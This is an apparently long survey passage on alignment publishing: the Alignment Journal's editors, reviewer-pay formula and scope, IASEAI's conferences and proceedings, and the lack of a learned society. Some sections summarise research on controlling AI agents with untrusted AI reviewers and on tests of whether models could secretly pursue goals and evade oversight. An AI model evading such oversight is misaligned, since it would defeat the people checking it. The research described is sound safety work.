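It is hard to say how much the money helped, because all the reviewers had the same offer and also had a conference deadline. When the founders described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked their opinion of the scheme. The trial does show that enough reviewers will write such abstracts when offered $100.

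### Editors, advisers and funders

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, are the journal's managing editors. They run its operations and strategy, while a board of eight senior editors decides scholarly questions. For most papers, a senior editor recruits an action editor, who leads the review much as an area chair does at a machine-learning conference. The full board hears appeals.

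The senior editors come from several fields. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a chair of AAAI's alignment track; Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for learning agents; the philosopher Seth Lazar; the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe; and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who left a university post to study how neural networks develop. This board can judge several kinds of theory but would find it harder to assess a user study or a proposal for regulation.

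The seven advisers include Aaronson, Irving and Hutter, as well as Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. They give strategic advice and do not normally handle papers. One of them may also serve as an ombudsman who hears complaints against the editors.

According to the Alignment Journal, most of its first-year funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also contributed, and Riedel's employer, NTT Research, has provided in-kind support. The organisation Principles of Intelligence is the journal's legal host and handles its money. It also hosts ILIAD, which has helped with the launch. The founders expect the journal to become an independent non-profit later.

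The Alignment Journal charges neither authors nor readers, and its senior editors choose their own successors. Researchers who dislike the journal's decisions can complain or publish elsewhere, but they cannot vote the board out.

### What a paper must do

The journal requires that a paper be correct, that it give insight into intelligent systems, and that at least some alignment researchers have nothing more valuable to read at the moment. The third criterion is much stricter than TMLR's rule that some readers should want to know the findings. The editors think a sound paper that might be useful to somebody one day belongs elsewhere. They do not require novelty, so a paper that explains existing results to researchers in another field can qualify if it meets the three criteria.

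Correctness depends partly on where authors put their caveats, and a serious enough objection belongs in the authors' abstract. This rule is one way to settle the negotiation between author and reviewer over how large a claim an article may make.

Publication in the journal is archival. Authors can submit an expanded version of a workshop or conference paper if they add something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Restoring proofs cut from the conference version is not enough. The founders acknowledge that the archival rule may deter authors who are wary of a new journal. An author who submits a paper gives up the chance to publish it at NeurIPS, and most employers have never heard of the journal.

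Every submission must also be available as a preprint under the authors' names. This rule could have excluded survey and position papers, because since 2025 arXiv has accepted them in computer science only after peer review. The journal allows exceptions when the appropriate server does not accept that type of paper.

### The price of a review

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, published a draft pay scale in April 2026. A reviewer's pay would be

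pay = q × (100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a

Here p is the number of pages, excluding appendices, and w is how many weeks before a four-week deadline the reviewer submits the review. An excellent review has q = 2, and any other acceptable review has q = 1. The value of a is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 otherwise.

For a 20-page paper, a reviewer who submits a standard review a week early would earn $500 + $100 = $600. A reviewer who submits an excellent review two weeks early and also writes the reviewer abstract would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

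For a paper of this length, reviewers can earn a larger bonus for quality than for speed, but the reverse is true for short papers. The base rate for five pages is $200, so an excellent review would earn an extra $200, while an ordinary one handed in three weeks early would earn an extra $300. Editors with a fixed budget would also have a reason to prefer short papers, which the founders accept because long papers take more of a reviewer's time.

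They expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper, more than three times what ODYSSEY spent. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so careful review would add 1.5 to 6 per cent to the cost. The scheme makes most sense for a small journal, since reviewing the papers submitted to the main track of NeurIPS in 2025 at the same rate would have cost about $65 million.

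Payment may also change why people review. The founders mention research on Israeli day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, because the fine had turned an obligation into a service with a price. Researchers who now review out of duty might start to ask whether $600 is worth a day of their time. Some cannot take the money, including most staff at the UK AI Security Institute and American national laboratories, as well as foreign students on certain visas. The journal planned to let them choose a charity to receive it, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

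Editors would decide which reviews are excellent, so they could favour their friends or reviewers who agree with them. The founders listed this as a risk and said they would change or abandon the payments if they saw bad effects.

In late October 2026 the journal still promised on its home page to pay reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. The page listed no amounts and no extra pay for quality, so it is uncertain whether the journal kept the rest of the April formula.

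### Finding reviewers and using AI

Conferences draw most of their reviewers from a fixed pool, which often includes the submitting authors, while the Alignment Journal's editors can ask anyone to review a paper. Authors may suggest reviewers, but editors will typically invite at most one of them. The journal also lists papers publicly once they have passed an editor's first check, and researchers can volunteer to review them. *SciPost Physics* already does something similar.

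If a paper appears on the public list and the journal never publishes it, people can infer that the reviewers rejected it or the authors withdrew it. Some machine-learning conferences already make rejections public, but a mathematician or philosopher may find this embarrassing.

Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion. Under the April plan, the journal would normally publish their names only if it accepted the paper. A junior researcher who wants to remain anonymous would therefore have a small reason to recommend rejection, although editors could agree to keep a reviewer's name confidential. Authors whose paper was rejected could publish the review discussion if they thought it had been unfair.

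The editors also use language models to look for reviewers. The Alignment Journal points to a weakness in tools that learn from citations which papers are related. If two groups study the same problem under different names and never cite each other, such a tool may not connect them. A language model might recognise the similarity from the text. A poor suggestion does little harm because an editor can ignore it. The founders report some encouraging anecdotes but no systematic test.

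Authors and reviewers may use AI as much as they like, but they remain responsible for what they submit. The founders doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. They are building a tool to find errors that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mistake in a calculation. They also plan to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, at about $30 a paper, but only after the reviewers have submitted their own reports, so that it does not influence what they look for.

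The best evidence on AI reviews comes from AAAI's 2026 conference. It provided one AI-written review, without a score, for each of 22,977 papers in its main track, at less than $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and the AI's biggest advantage was finding technical errors. Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

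People with strong feelings were perhaps more likely to answer the survey, but the pattern is plausible. So AI reviews could help a good deal with the journal's first criterion, correctness. They seem less suited to assessing insight and value, which depend on the kind of judgement that the respondents found lacking.

### How much alignment research fits

The scope is narrower than the name suggests. The editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Their examples include a theorem, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee and a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They welcome experiments that test or support such a claim. They also ask for negative results, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain.

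They normally decline benchmarks, datasets and evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, unless the paper also makes a theoretical or conceptual advance. They also decline interpretability papers that report findings about a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Governance, human-AI interaction and most security engineering are out of scope for now.

The table applies these rules to some of the alignment work from earlier sections. Its verdicts are interpretations of the published rules, and the editors might decide differently.

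| Work | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | Fits | Theorems about a broad class of environments |
| *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | Fits | A formal model with general results |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Doubtful | A general question, but results from particular models |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Doubtful | A training method that its authors judged largely by performance |
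| The logit lens | Probably declined | Observations of one model, with no formal claim |
| *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* | Probably declined | Tests of attacks and defences, with little theory |
| IBM's method for detecting backdoors | Probably declined | A defence that its authors judged by how well it worked |

These seven works are not a representative sample, but the doubtful and declined ones include some of the most influential. Christiano, who now advises the journal, led one of them.

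Nobody seems to have classified the whole literature by these rules. Most papers in AAAI's alignment track appear to be experiments on existing models, and the journal would probably reject many of them. More of the work on the Alignment Forum would fit, where theory was more common than on arXiv in 2022, though much of it would need rewriting. The rules therefore exclude a large part of current alignment research, probably including most of the experimental work.

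This is partly deliberate, because the founders want papers that need more careful checking than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine-learning conference, for example because they don't improve a benchmark score. An author with a good experiment can already submit it to NeurIPS or TMLR. Findings about a particular model can also go out of date within months, when its developer releases the next one.

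The logit lens is a reason for caution about this rule, because a reviewer in 2020 could not have told from the original post whether the method would still matter once GPT-2 was obsolete.

The rules on experiments can also conflict. The editors say they especially welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, but they decline evaluations of a model's tendencies that offer no theoretical advance. A careful study showing that a leading model deceives its users could fall under either rule, and its authors won't know which applies until an editor reads it.

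The founders hope to give alignment researchers a main place to publish, because no existing venue fills that role. A journal of theory would be useful to theorists, but it could hardly be alignment's flagship journal while researchers who test models, study users or work on oversight by governments have to publish elsewhere.

### A journal or another conference

The founders considered starting a conference, as is usual in machine learning. Conferences bring people together, give them a deadline and can have authors review one another's papers. The founders decided against one because they thought other considerations were more important.

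An author who misses an annual conference's deadline or has a paper rejected may have to wait a year. This matters less in a subject with many suitable conferences, but the founders did not think alignment was such a subject. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring fields, who would not be in a conference's pool. They thought deadlines encouraged sloppy reviewing, and hoped instead to motivate reviewers with money and authors with periodic prizes. Organising a meeting would also have taken time away from reviewing.

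Another field has since reached a similar conclusion. On 29 October 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which had reviewed papers once a year for the Reinforcement Learning Conference, began accepting submissions all year. Its editors explained that assigning all the reviewers at once meant choosing people for their availability, not always their expertise, and that some decisions were hasty because they all had to go out on the same day. Authors will still present their papers at the conference.

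That example supports the founders' case against annual review more than their case against a meeting. Reinforcement learning researchers kept both, and ILIAD's conferences could give the Alignment Journal's authors somewhere to meet.

TMLR is a harder comparison because it already reviews papers all year, so an alignment theorist could ask why the field needs anything else. The Alignment Journal can offer reviewers from philosophy or physics and a public explanation of the paper's strengths and faults. Whether that is worth giving up TMLR's established reputation will depend on how good the reviews are.

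### Objections to the plan

When the founders announced the journal in early 2026, readers raised several objections, and some of the answers have since changed.

One reader thought "alignment" was the wrong name because the word refers to giving AI systems the right values, whereas the planned scope was closer to theoretical AI safety. The reader's research, for example, concerns systems that would be safe for reasons other than their values. The founders kept the name, but the published scope addresses much of this objection. It describes the journal's purpose in terms of alignment but also invites work on understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, which leaves room for this reader's research.

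Another reader believed that most of the important questions were philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy, even when the author was still unclear about the ideas. Riedel replied that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. He also worried about starting a technical journal with work judged by less objective standards, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". But he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and he asked for examples of papers the reader would want it to publish.

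The final scope partly meets this request. It welcomes moral philosophy and decision theory, and Lazar can handle philosophical papers. An exploratory essay would still not qualify, because arguments must be precise enough to be wrong. Such essays will presumably stay on the Forum, which accepts unfinished work.

Someone else asked about replications. One of the founders said the journal did not plan to take them at first because it wanted a tight theoretical scope, and suspected that they mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The journal's stated scope does include refutations of published results, so a replication that overturned a general claim might qualify. One that confirmed an earlier experiment probably would not, although readers need to know about successful replications too.

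Riedel gave a similar answer to a suggestion that editors accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knows the results. This would stop journals from favouring striking findings. He expected this bias to be a smaller problem for theoretical work than for psychology, and thought that requiring plans in advance would be too cumbersome for exploratory research.

Riedel was asked what would happen if AI companies offered to support the journal in the hope of making their own evaluations more prestigious. He thought the money was not worth the risk of bias, or of the appearance of bias. He would consider personal donations from people who work at the companies, and ideally wanted many different funders.

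The journal refuses company money, but one of its senior editors, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and it has advisers who work there and at OpenAI. It would be hard to assemble an expert board without such people, and their affiliations are public. Even so, the journal needs clear rules on who may handle a colleague's paper, and in April it had not yet settled its policy on conflicts of interest.

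Charitable funders can also shape a field, as the Sloan Foundation did in cognitive science. The Alignment Journal depends on a few donors who care about the risks of advanced AI. Its founders acknowledged that funders would influence how it developed, but said the journal would not judge papers by their political usefulness.

The last complaint came from a reader who warned that phrases in the first announcement, such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact", might make academics outside the LessWrong community feel that it was not meant for them. Riedel answered that the founders had not been aiming at LessWrong and that this was how they tended to talk. He promised more conventional wording. The exchange supports the complaint that alignment researchers have become insular, since the founders wanted to reach outsiders and did not notice that they were using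 insiders' jargon.

### The first submissions

Riedel had said that the journal might take its first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. The editors first invited selected authors around the end of the summer and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open, as planned. By then the founders had begun to call reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

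The Alignment Journal listed four papers under review that day and showed no published articles. One of the four considers how to control an AI agent when the only reviewers available are other AI systems, which may not be trustworthy either. Each reviewer on a panel reports whether a proposed action would serve its own goals better than a safe default. Suppose that the owner's gain from the action, compared with the default, is

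G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ + r

where g₁ to gₙ are the reviewers' own gains, none of the weights w is negative, and r is never negative for any possible action. If every reviewer honestly approves, none of the g's is negative, so G cannot be negative either. The owner is protected even if no single reviewer shares the owner's goals. To let an action go ahead despite k objections, the panel needs a similar formula to hold after the removal of any k reviewers. The paper also deals with reviewers that vote strategically and includes experiments with existing models.

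Another paper is about when a system with slightly wrong values would cause a catastrophe if it became powerful enough to optimise for them. A third extends a proof that any sufficiently capable general agent must contain a model of its environment. The fourth, "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", reviews 23 methods for controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations.

Three of these papers state assumptions about agents and prove what follows, so they seem to come from a field with a common style. On Kuhn's account, this similarity in early contributions would be a sign that agreement came before the journal. But the editors had asked for theorems and invited the first authors themselves, so the similarity may show only that the editors chose consistently.

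The editors had found three of the nine reviewers they needed, and two of the papers had none. Some of the papers may have arrived only days earlier. Riedel hoped to publish papers about a month after submission, though he did not expect to be that fast at first.

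## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and its conference

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a non-profit with headquarters in Paris. It publishes technical work on making AI systems safe, along with papers on governance and on how people interact with AI, both of which the Alignment Journal declines. IASEAI has members, an annual conference and, since July 2026, formal proceedings, so it looks much like a learned society, although alignment is only one of its subjects.

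### Founding, members and money

CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated to IASEAI, traces the association to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Cooperation between governments on AI then lost momentum. In May 2024 a steering committee led by Stuart Russell set out to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". IASEAI became a non-profit corporation in November 2024, three months before its first conference.

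Bioinformaticians held their first conference four years before they founded ISCB, whereas IASEAI was founded before its first conference. IASEAI's founders wanted to influence governments, which is easier for an organisation with a name and a legal form than for a group that meets once a year.

Russell, the association's president, has worked on alignment for years and co-wrote the original version of the off-switch game. Mark Nitzberg is interim executive director, Julia Irwin is interim associate executive director, and Loy Sheflott is general manager. Amir Banifatemi sits on the board.

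IASEAI has more than 2,000 individual members, as well as affiliated organisations. A Council develops its policies and gives strategic advice on community, research, policy and education. CDAC's director, Helen McElhinney, was appointed to the first Council. ICT4Peace, which works on autonomous weapons among other things, became an affiliate by invitation. Neither organisation mentions a vote, so it is unclear whether ordinary members elect the Council, the board or the president. If they don't, they are more like supporters of a campaign than members of a learned society.

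McElhinney sits on the Council's Community Committee with Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance. She also chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI systems shape decisions about them. Most of these people are best known for work on ethics, policy or the harms of current systems, though a committee on research might well have members with different backgrounds.

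Much of the association's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's notice *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the first conference, lists a grant of $1,850,000. Its notice of the same title from 2026 lists another $1,950,000. Both grants are for general support, so IASEAI can decide how to spend them.

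To replace the second grant with membership fees, IASEAI would have to charge

$1,950,000 / 2,000 members = $975 per member

which is far more than most people would pay to belong to an academic society. The association may have other income, but it would clearly find it hard to keep its present budget if the institute lost interest. The Alignment Journal also depends on a few donors. ISCB was in a safer position when it started, because its conference was already making a surplus.

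### Two conferences in Paris

According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, the first meeting was free and by invitation only. People applied with a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. IASEAI held it at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit, where governments were due to discuss AI. FAR.AI, by contrast, holds its Alignment Workshops alongside machine-learning conferences.

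| | First conference | Second conference |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6–7 February 2025 | 24–26 February 2026 |
| Place | OECD headquarters | UNESCO House |
| Way in for speakers | An abstract, followed by an invitation | Anonymous review of full papers, with separate calls for workshops |
| Reported attendance | "Thousands", according to CDAC | More than 800, from 65 countries, according to Forbes |

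The attendance figures are hard to reconcile. If thousands of people had come to the OECD, attendance would have fallen by more than half in the second year, while the association was growing. CDAC may have counted people who watched online. The 2026 figure comes from Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*, an admiring article that the non-profit Fathom republished. Fathom had helped propose a workshop at the conference, so it had some interest in making the event sound important. The article describes all 800 as researchers, but the programme also included auditors and campaigners.

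Forbes called the event "the most important AI governance meeting of 2026", and much of the programme covered governance. *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* (Werner, 2026) describes a full-day workshop on "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed with Bri Treece of Fathom. In these markets, a government sets the results it wants and private organisations check whether AI companies achieve them. In the afternoon, participants acted out a negotiation between a government and a private overseer in a field such as healthcare or finance. They had to agree on who was accountable, what the overseer would disclose and how to handle conflicts of interest. The organisers then added system failures and disputes to test the agreement.

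The AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* records another session, in which speakers presented an index of AI and human rights and another of AI and democratic values. AIMII, a new workshop on manipulation and the integrity of information, invited posters and short talks. The deadline was 10 January, with decisions due a week later.

IASEAI runs its own conference, so it can offer the same workshop a place every year. This could help alignment researchers, whose workshops have often moved or lapsed.

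Full papers went through a more formal process. IASEAI allowed ten pages plus references, with technical appendices of any length, and used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know one another's names. Authors could still post a preprint under their own names if they did not say where they had submitted it. The instructions closely follow NeurIPS's template, including the sample references, but authors could use Word instead of LaTeX, the software that computer scientists prefer.

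IASEAI does not seem to have published the number of submissions or the acceptance rate. A hiring committee would want to know how selective the conference is, but nobody outside the association can tell without these figures. An acceptance rate would help but not settle the matter, since a new conference may attract weak papers.

### Formal proceedings

AAAI Press, which also printed the first ISMB proceedings, published the papers from the second conference on 15 July 2026, about four and a half months after the meeting. Researchers with accepted papers had to send in a final version, the files used to produce it and a copyright form. AAAI Press staff then checked the formatting and the information that search engines use to find a paper, but did not judge the research.

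Each paper had a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps working if the paper's web address changes, and a file in PDF/A, a version of PDF designed for long-term storage. Authors could choose a licence that lets anyone reuse the paper with credit if their employers or funders insisted on one. The press did not publish supplementary material, but suggested that authors put long appendices in a separate version on a preprint server and link the two.

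A talk at the first conference could go on a CV, but a paper in the proceedings can also be cited by other people and looked up by an employer. Publication in the proceedings should matter most to authors from law, policy or the social sciences, whose papers may not suit NeurIPS. An alignment researcher with a good experiment gains less, because AAAI's alignment track already offers archival publication at a much older conference. According to dblp's *40th AAAI 2026*, that conference ended on 27 January, four weeks before IASEAI's began, so the two compete for work from nearly the same year.

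The ten-page limit, three pages more than the alignment track allows, may attract authors who have to explain an unfamiliar threat before proposing a defence against it.

### What the papers are about

The website of the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference lists 58 items, all or nearly all of them papers. The table sorts the 25 papers on pages 369 to 723, whose first authors run from Li to Scher. Because the proceedings are in alphabetical order by first author, there is no obvious reason why the subjects of these 25 papers should be unusual.

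Each paper appears once, under the main subject of its title. A paper about how to test or assess AI systems counts as evaluation, whatever the test is for. A paper about laws, public policy, company policies or official approval counts as governance.

| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 6 | Tests for stealth in leading models; a simulator of rare driving situations; checks on replies to people with psychosis |
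| Governance | 6 | The EU's AI Act; coordination between companies' safety policies; who controls data centres outside the United States |
| Ethics and fairness | 4 | Bias in images and text; fairness in recommendations; AI companies' environmental claims |
| Alignment and safety methods | 3 | Safety filters; guardrails; changes to a model's safeguards during further training |
| Privacy | 2 | Protecting personal data that a model learned from or is handling |
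| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Which tasks people want robots to do; AI in mental health support |
| Other | 2 | Predicting foot complications in diabetic patients; the split between safety and ethics research |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, an index of "AI pluralism" is under ethics but could have gone under evaluation. Moving a few such papers would not make alignment methods a large category.

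One of the three papers on methods, by Donggeon David Oh and colleagues, is about safety filters. A filter sits between a program that is learning by trial and error and the machine it controls. When the program proposes an action a, the filter carries out

a, if the machine could still avoid failure afterwards,

b, otherwise,

where b is a safe backup action. If a delivery robot tries to drive towards a staircase so fast that it could not stop in time, the filter brakes. Engineers have worried that constant interference would stop the program from learning the best way to do its job. Oh and colleagues proved that it need not, provided that the filter steps in only when it has to. The program can eventually do as well as the best strategy that never causes a failure.

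This is a strong guarantee, but someone has to define failure first. It is easy to define a fall down the stairs and very hard to define something like misleading a user. Much alignment research is about failures that nobody can write a definition for, so a proof that depends on a definition leaves out a large part of the problem.

Another paper, by Ravi Pandya and colleagues, applies the same approach to generative AI. Ordinary guardrails detect a dangerous request or answer and make the system refuse. Refusing can be unsafe, for example if an AI system driving a car stops giving instructions. Pandya and colleagues want the guardrail to look ahead and steer the system towards a safe action. Jaime Fernández Fisac is an author of both papers, which suggests that robotics has something to offer people who work on language models.

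The evaluation paper closest to alignment is by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who asked whether leading models could secretly pursue goals of their own. They used five tests of whether a model could get around oversight and eleven of whether it understood its own situation well enough to exploit it. None of the 2025 models they tested did well enough to worry them.

With this paper and the three on methods, four of the 25 papers are about making systems behave as intended or checking whether they do. If the rest of the proceedings are similar, there are about

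(4 / 25) × 58 ≈ 9

such papers in all. The estimate is rough. If the 25 were a random sample, the true number could be as low as four or as high as 18. AAAI's alignment track would still be ahead if only a third of its 106 papers that year were really about alignment.

Counting by title also misses papers motivated by alignment. Four MIRI researchers contributed a proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that limited the scale of AI training and restricted dangerous research, and inspectors would track AI chips. The paper is about governance, but the researchers want the agreement because they do not think anyone knows how to align a superintelligence.

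IASEAI's conference therefore covers a wider field than alignment, or even than AI safety as most alignment researchers use the term. The diabetes paper, for example, would fit easily in a medical journal. FAccT and AIES already cover much of the ethics and governance, so IASEAI is new mainly because it puts these subjects next to work on deceptive models and superintelligence, under a president who believes both kinds of work matter.

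### Whether safety and ethics belong together

IASEAI's case for combining safety and ethics is partly practical. According to CDAC, the association wants to develop the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI" and push for rules that companies cannot write for themselves. The same rule can serve both safety and ethics. If companies had to disclose when an AI system was making decisions, someone who was denied a benefit could challenge the decision, and a regulator could notice that a system had more authority than anyone intended. Ethics organisations, including Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have been willing to join.

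In "Mind the Gap!", one of the papers in the proceedings, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller argue instead that the safety and ethics communities both lose by working apart and should work together more. They studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were within one of the two communities, and a small number of papers accounted for most of the links between them.

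Their figures show that the groups are separate, but it is harder to show that the separation does harm. Chemists rarely write papers with economists, and few people see that as a problem. The case for harm is stronger here because both groups study the same models and often use the same tools. For instance, a finding that further training weakens a model's safeguards matters both to people worried about racist output and to those worried about biological weapons.

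*AI Safety for Everyone*, the 2025 survey of peer-reviewed research, also favours a broad definition. It argues that equating AI safety with existential risk may put off researchers who work on more ordinary failures and don't share that concern.

Both sides have objections to a joint organisation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Russell signed, asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two others, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored people whom AI was already harming. On this view, a joint organisation would lend ethics researchers' credibility to a cause that draws attention away from their own. Three years later Mitchell was on a committee of an association that Russell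 leads and the institute funds. She may not have changed her mind about the letter, but she evidently saw some benefit in taking part.

Some alignment researchers object that a broad label hides the hardest problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has promoted the deliberately clumsy name "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thinks "AI safety" has come to mean too many things. The Alignment Journal's founders took the milder course of giving their journal a narrow scope.

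These critics are right that the problems differ. If a bank wants to avoid lending in poor neighbourhoods and builds a program that does exactly that, the program is aligned with its designers, but the result may still be unjust. Someone with admirable goals could also build a system that fails to pursue them. Solving one problem would not solve the other, so a conference with many good papers on fairness may be making no progress on alignment.

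The two fields can still share an organisation. Doctors who study cancer and doctors who study malaria belong to the same medical associations without harm to their research, because each group also has its own journals and meetings. Alignment researchers have fewer journals and meetings of their own, so they have more reason to worry about being a minority at somebody else's conference.

The conference's papers need reviewers from different fields, because a specialist in European law cannot check a proof about safety filters, and a control engineer may not know whether an argument about the AI Act is new. IASEAI can assign separate reviewers to each subject, and presumably does. But if the authors also attend separate sessions, meeting in the same building in Paris will do little to reduce the division that Roytburg and Miller found.

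## Professional bodies and the absence of an alignment society

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has members and an annual conference, but it covers far more than alignment. There seems to be no learned society for alignment researchers alone. They have a journal, meetings and grants, but do not elect the people who run these.

### What members get from a society

The American Historical Association is a typical learned society. Anyone interested in history can join by paying a year's dues, which entitles them to vote and hold office. The editor of the *American Historical Review* is one of the association's appointed officers, so members have some indirect influence over who runs the journal. At a foundation or an ordinary non-profit, the donors and the board make such decisions.

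AI researchers have a similar society in AAAI, which runs the alignment track. Under AAAI's bylaws, each regular member has one vote. Members elect four councillors a year to three-year terms. They also elect a president-elect, who becomes president two years later. A committee nominates the candidates, but members can add a council candidate to the ballot with a petition signed by 5 per cent of voters or at least 500 people. Students can join but cannot vote, a rule that would exclude many people in a field as young as alignment.

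AAAI also awards prizes and chooses fellows. A hiring committee that cannot judge a researcher's paper on reward tampering can still see that the researcher is an AAAI fellow. Alignment researchers can win these honours, but they compete for them with everyone else in AI.

Many societies have a code of conduct too. ACM's *Key Issues and Resources* describes three years of consultation with the association's 100,000 members over its code of ethics. A society can also punish misconduct, as AAAI's council can by expelling a member for cause after a hearing and a two-thirds vote. Unlike a doctor who loses a medical licence, an expelled member can keep working, so these codes depend mostly on members caring about their reputations.

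### Who does these jobs now

ACM has had a special interest group on AI, SIGAI, since 1966. It sponsors conferences, gives awards and publishes a newsletter. ACM (2025) listed two candidates for each of the group's three offices. *Tulane's Nicholas Mattei Elected Chair of ACM SIGAI* (Tulane University) reports that the sitting chair won re-election. The engineering society IEEE has a Computational Intelligence Society, which also holds elections and publishes several journals. Alignment researchers can join either group, but they would be a small minority.

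The organisations that work more directly on AI safety do not give individual researchers a vote. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. Its members are companies, so an alignment researcher can take part through an employer such as Anthropic but not through a university.

Governments have their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began at a 2024 meeting in San Francisco with nine countries and the European Union as members. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

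The network does some of the work a society might do. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for outside evaluators and a meeting in Seoul alongside ICML. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep useful logs. Common standards would help alignment researchers, but governments decide what the network works on.

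The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and Principles of Intelligence are non-profits that support researchers through meetings, fellowships and other programmes. As the legal host of the Alignment Journal, Principles of Intelligence comes closest to the role of a society that owns a journal, but nobody seems to have proposed handing the journal to a membership body.

| Body | Who belongs | Who chooses its leaders | Journal or meetings | Prizes and code of conduct | Whom it can speak for |
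|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Individuals who pay dues | Regular members | Annual conference, *AI Magazine* | Prizes, fellows, a code for events | AI researchers in the society |
| ACM SIGAI | Individual members | Members | Conferences, a newsletter | Awards, ACM's code of ethics | Its members, within ACM's rules |
| IEEE Computational Intelligence Society | Individual members | Members elect its governing committee | Journals and conferences | Awards, IEEE's code of ethics | Its members, within IEEE's rules |
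| Frontier Model Forum | Companies | Member companies | Workshops and reports | – | Member companies |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Governments | Meetings and guidance | – | Member institutes |
| Center for AI Safety | No voting membership | Its board | Occasional workshops | Prize competitions | Itself |
| FAR.AI | No voting membership | Its board | The Alignment Workshop | – | Itself |
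| Principles of Intelligence | No voting membership | Its board | Legal host of the Alignment Journal and ILIAD | – | Itself |

A dash marks a function that the body is not known to perform.

National associations do not obviously fill the gap. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched publicly in February 2025, brings together research institutions and is China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. There may be smaller societies that are unknown abroad, since a group with a few dozen members and a website in Korean or Portuguese could easily go unnoticed. Proposals for new bodies also tend to have organisations as members. *An international collaborative hub for advancing AI safety* proposes a body whose core members would typically be leading AI companies, which would share safety research in return for access to other members' work. University groups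 would belong to a separate tier.

### How a society takes a position

If most alignment researchers agreed that no company should let AI systems design their own successors without some new safeguard, no organisation could announce this on their behalf.

At the American Physical Society, any member can propose a statement to the Panel on Public Affairs. If the panel accepts the idea, a subcommittee writes a draft and the panel votes on it. The society's Council then comments, and its Board votes on whether to continue. All members have 30 days to comment, after which the subcommittee can revise the draft or drop it. A revised draft goes back to the Board and then to the Council, which decides whether to adopt it. The process can take up to a year. A statement stays in force for five years, after which the society revises or archives it.

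Most physicists never vote on the wording, so an APS statement does not prove that most of them agree with it. But they can object before the society speaks for them and elect different representatives afterwards.

Other societies also restrict who may speak for them. At ACM, only the Council or Executive Committee can adopt an official policy statement, and papers by its European policy committee represent only that committee's views. A task force at the American Anthropological Association designed a process in which any member could request a statement, but the association would consult its sections, committees and lawyers before releasing one.

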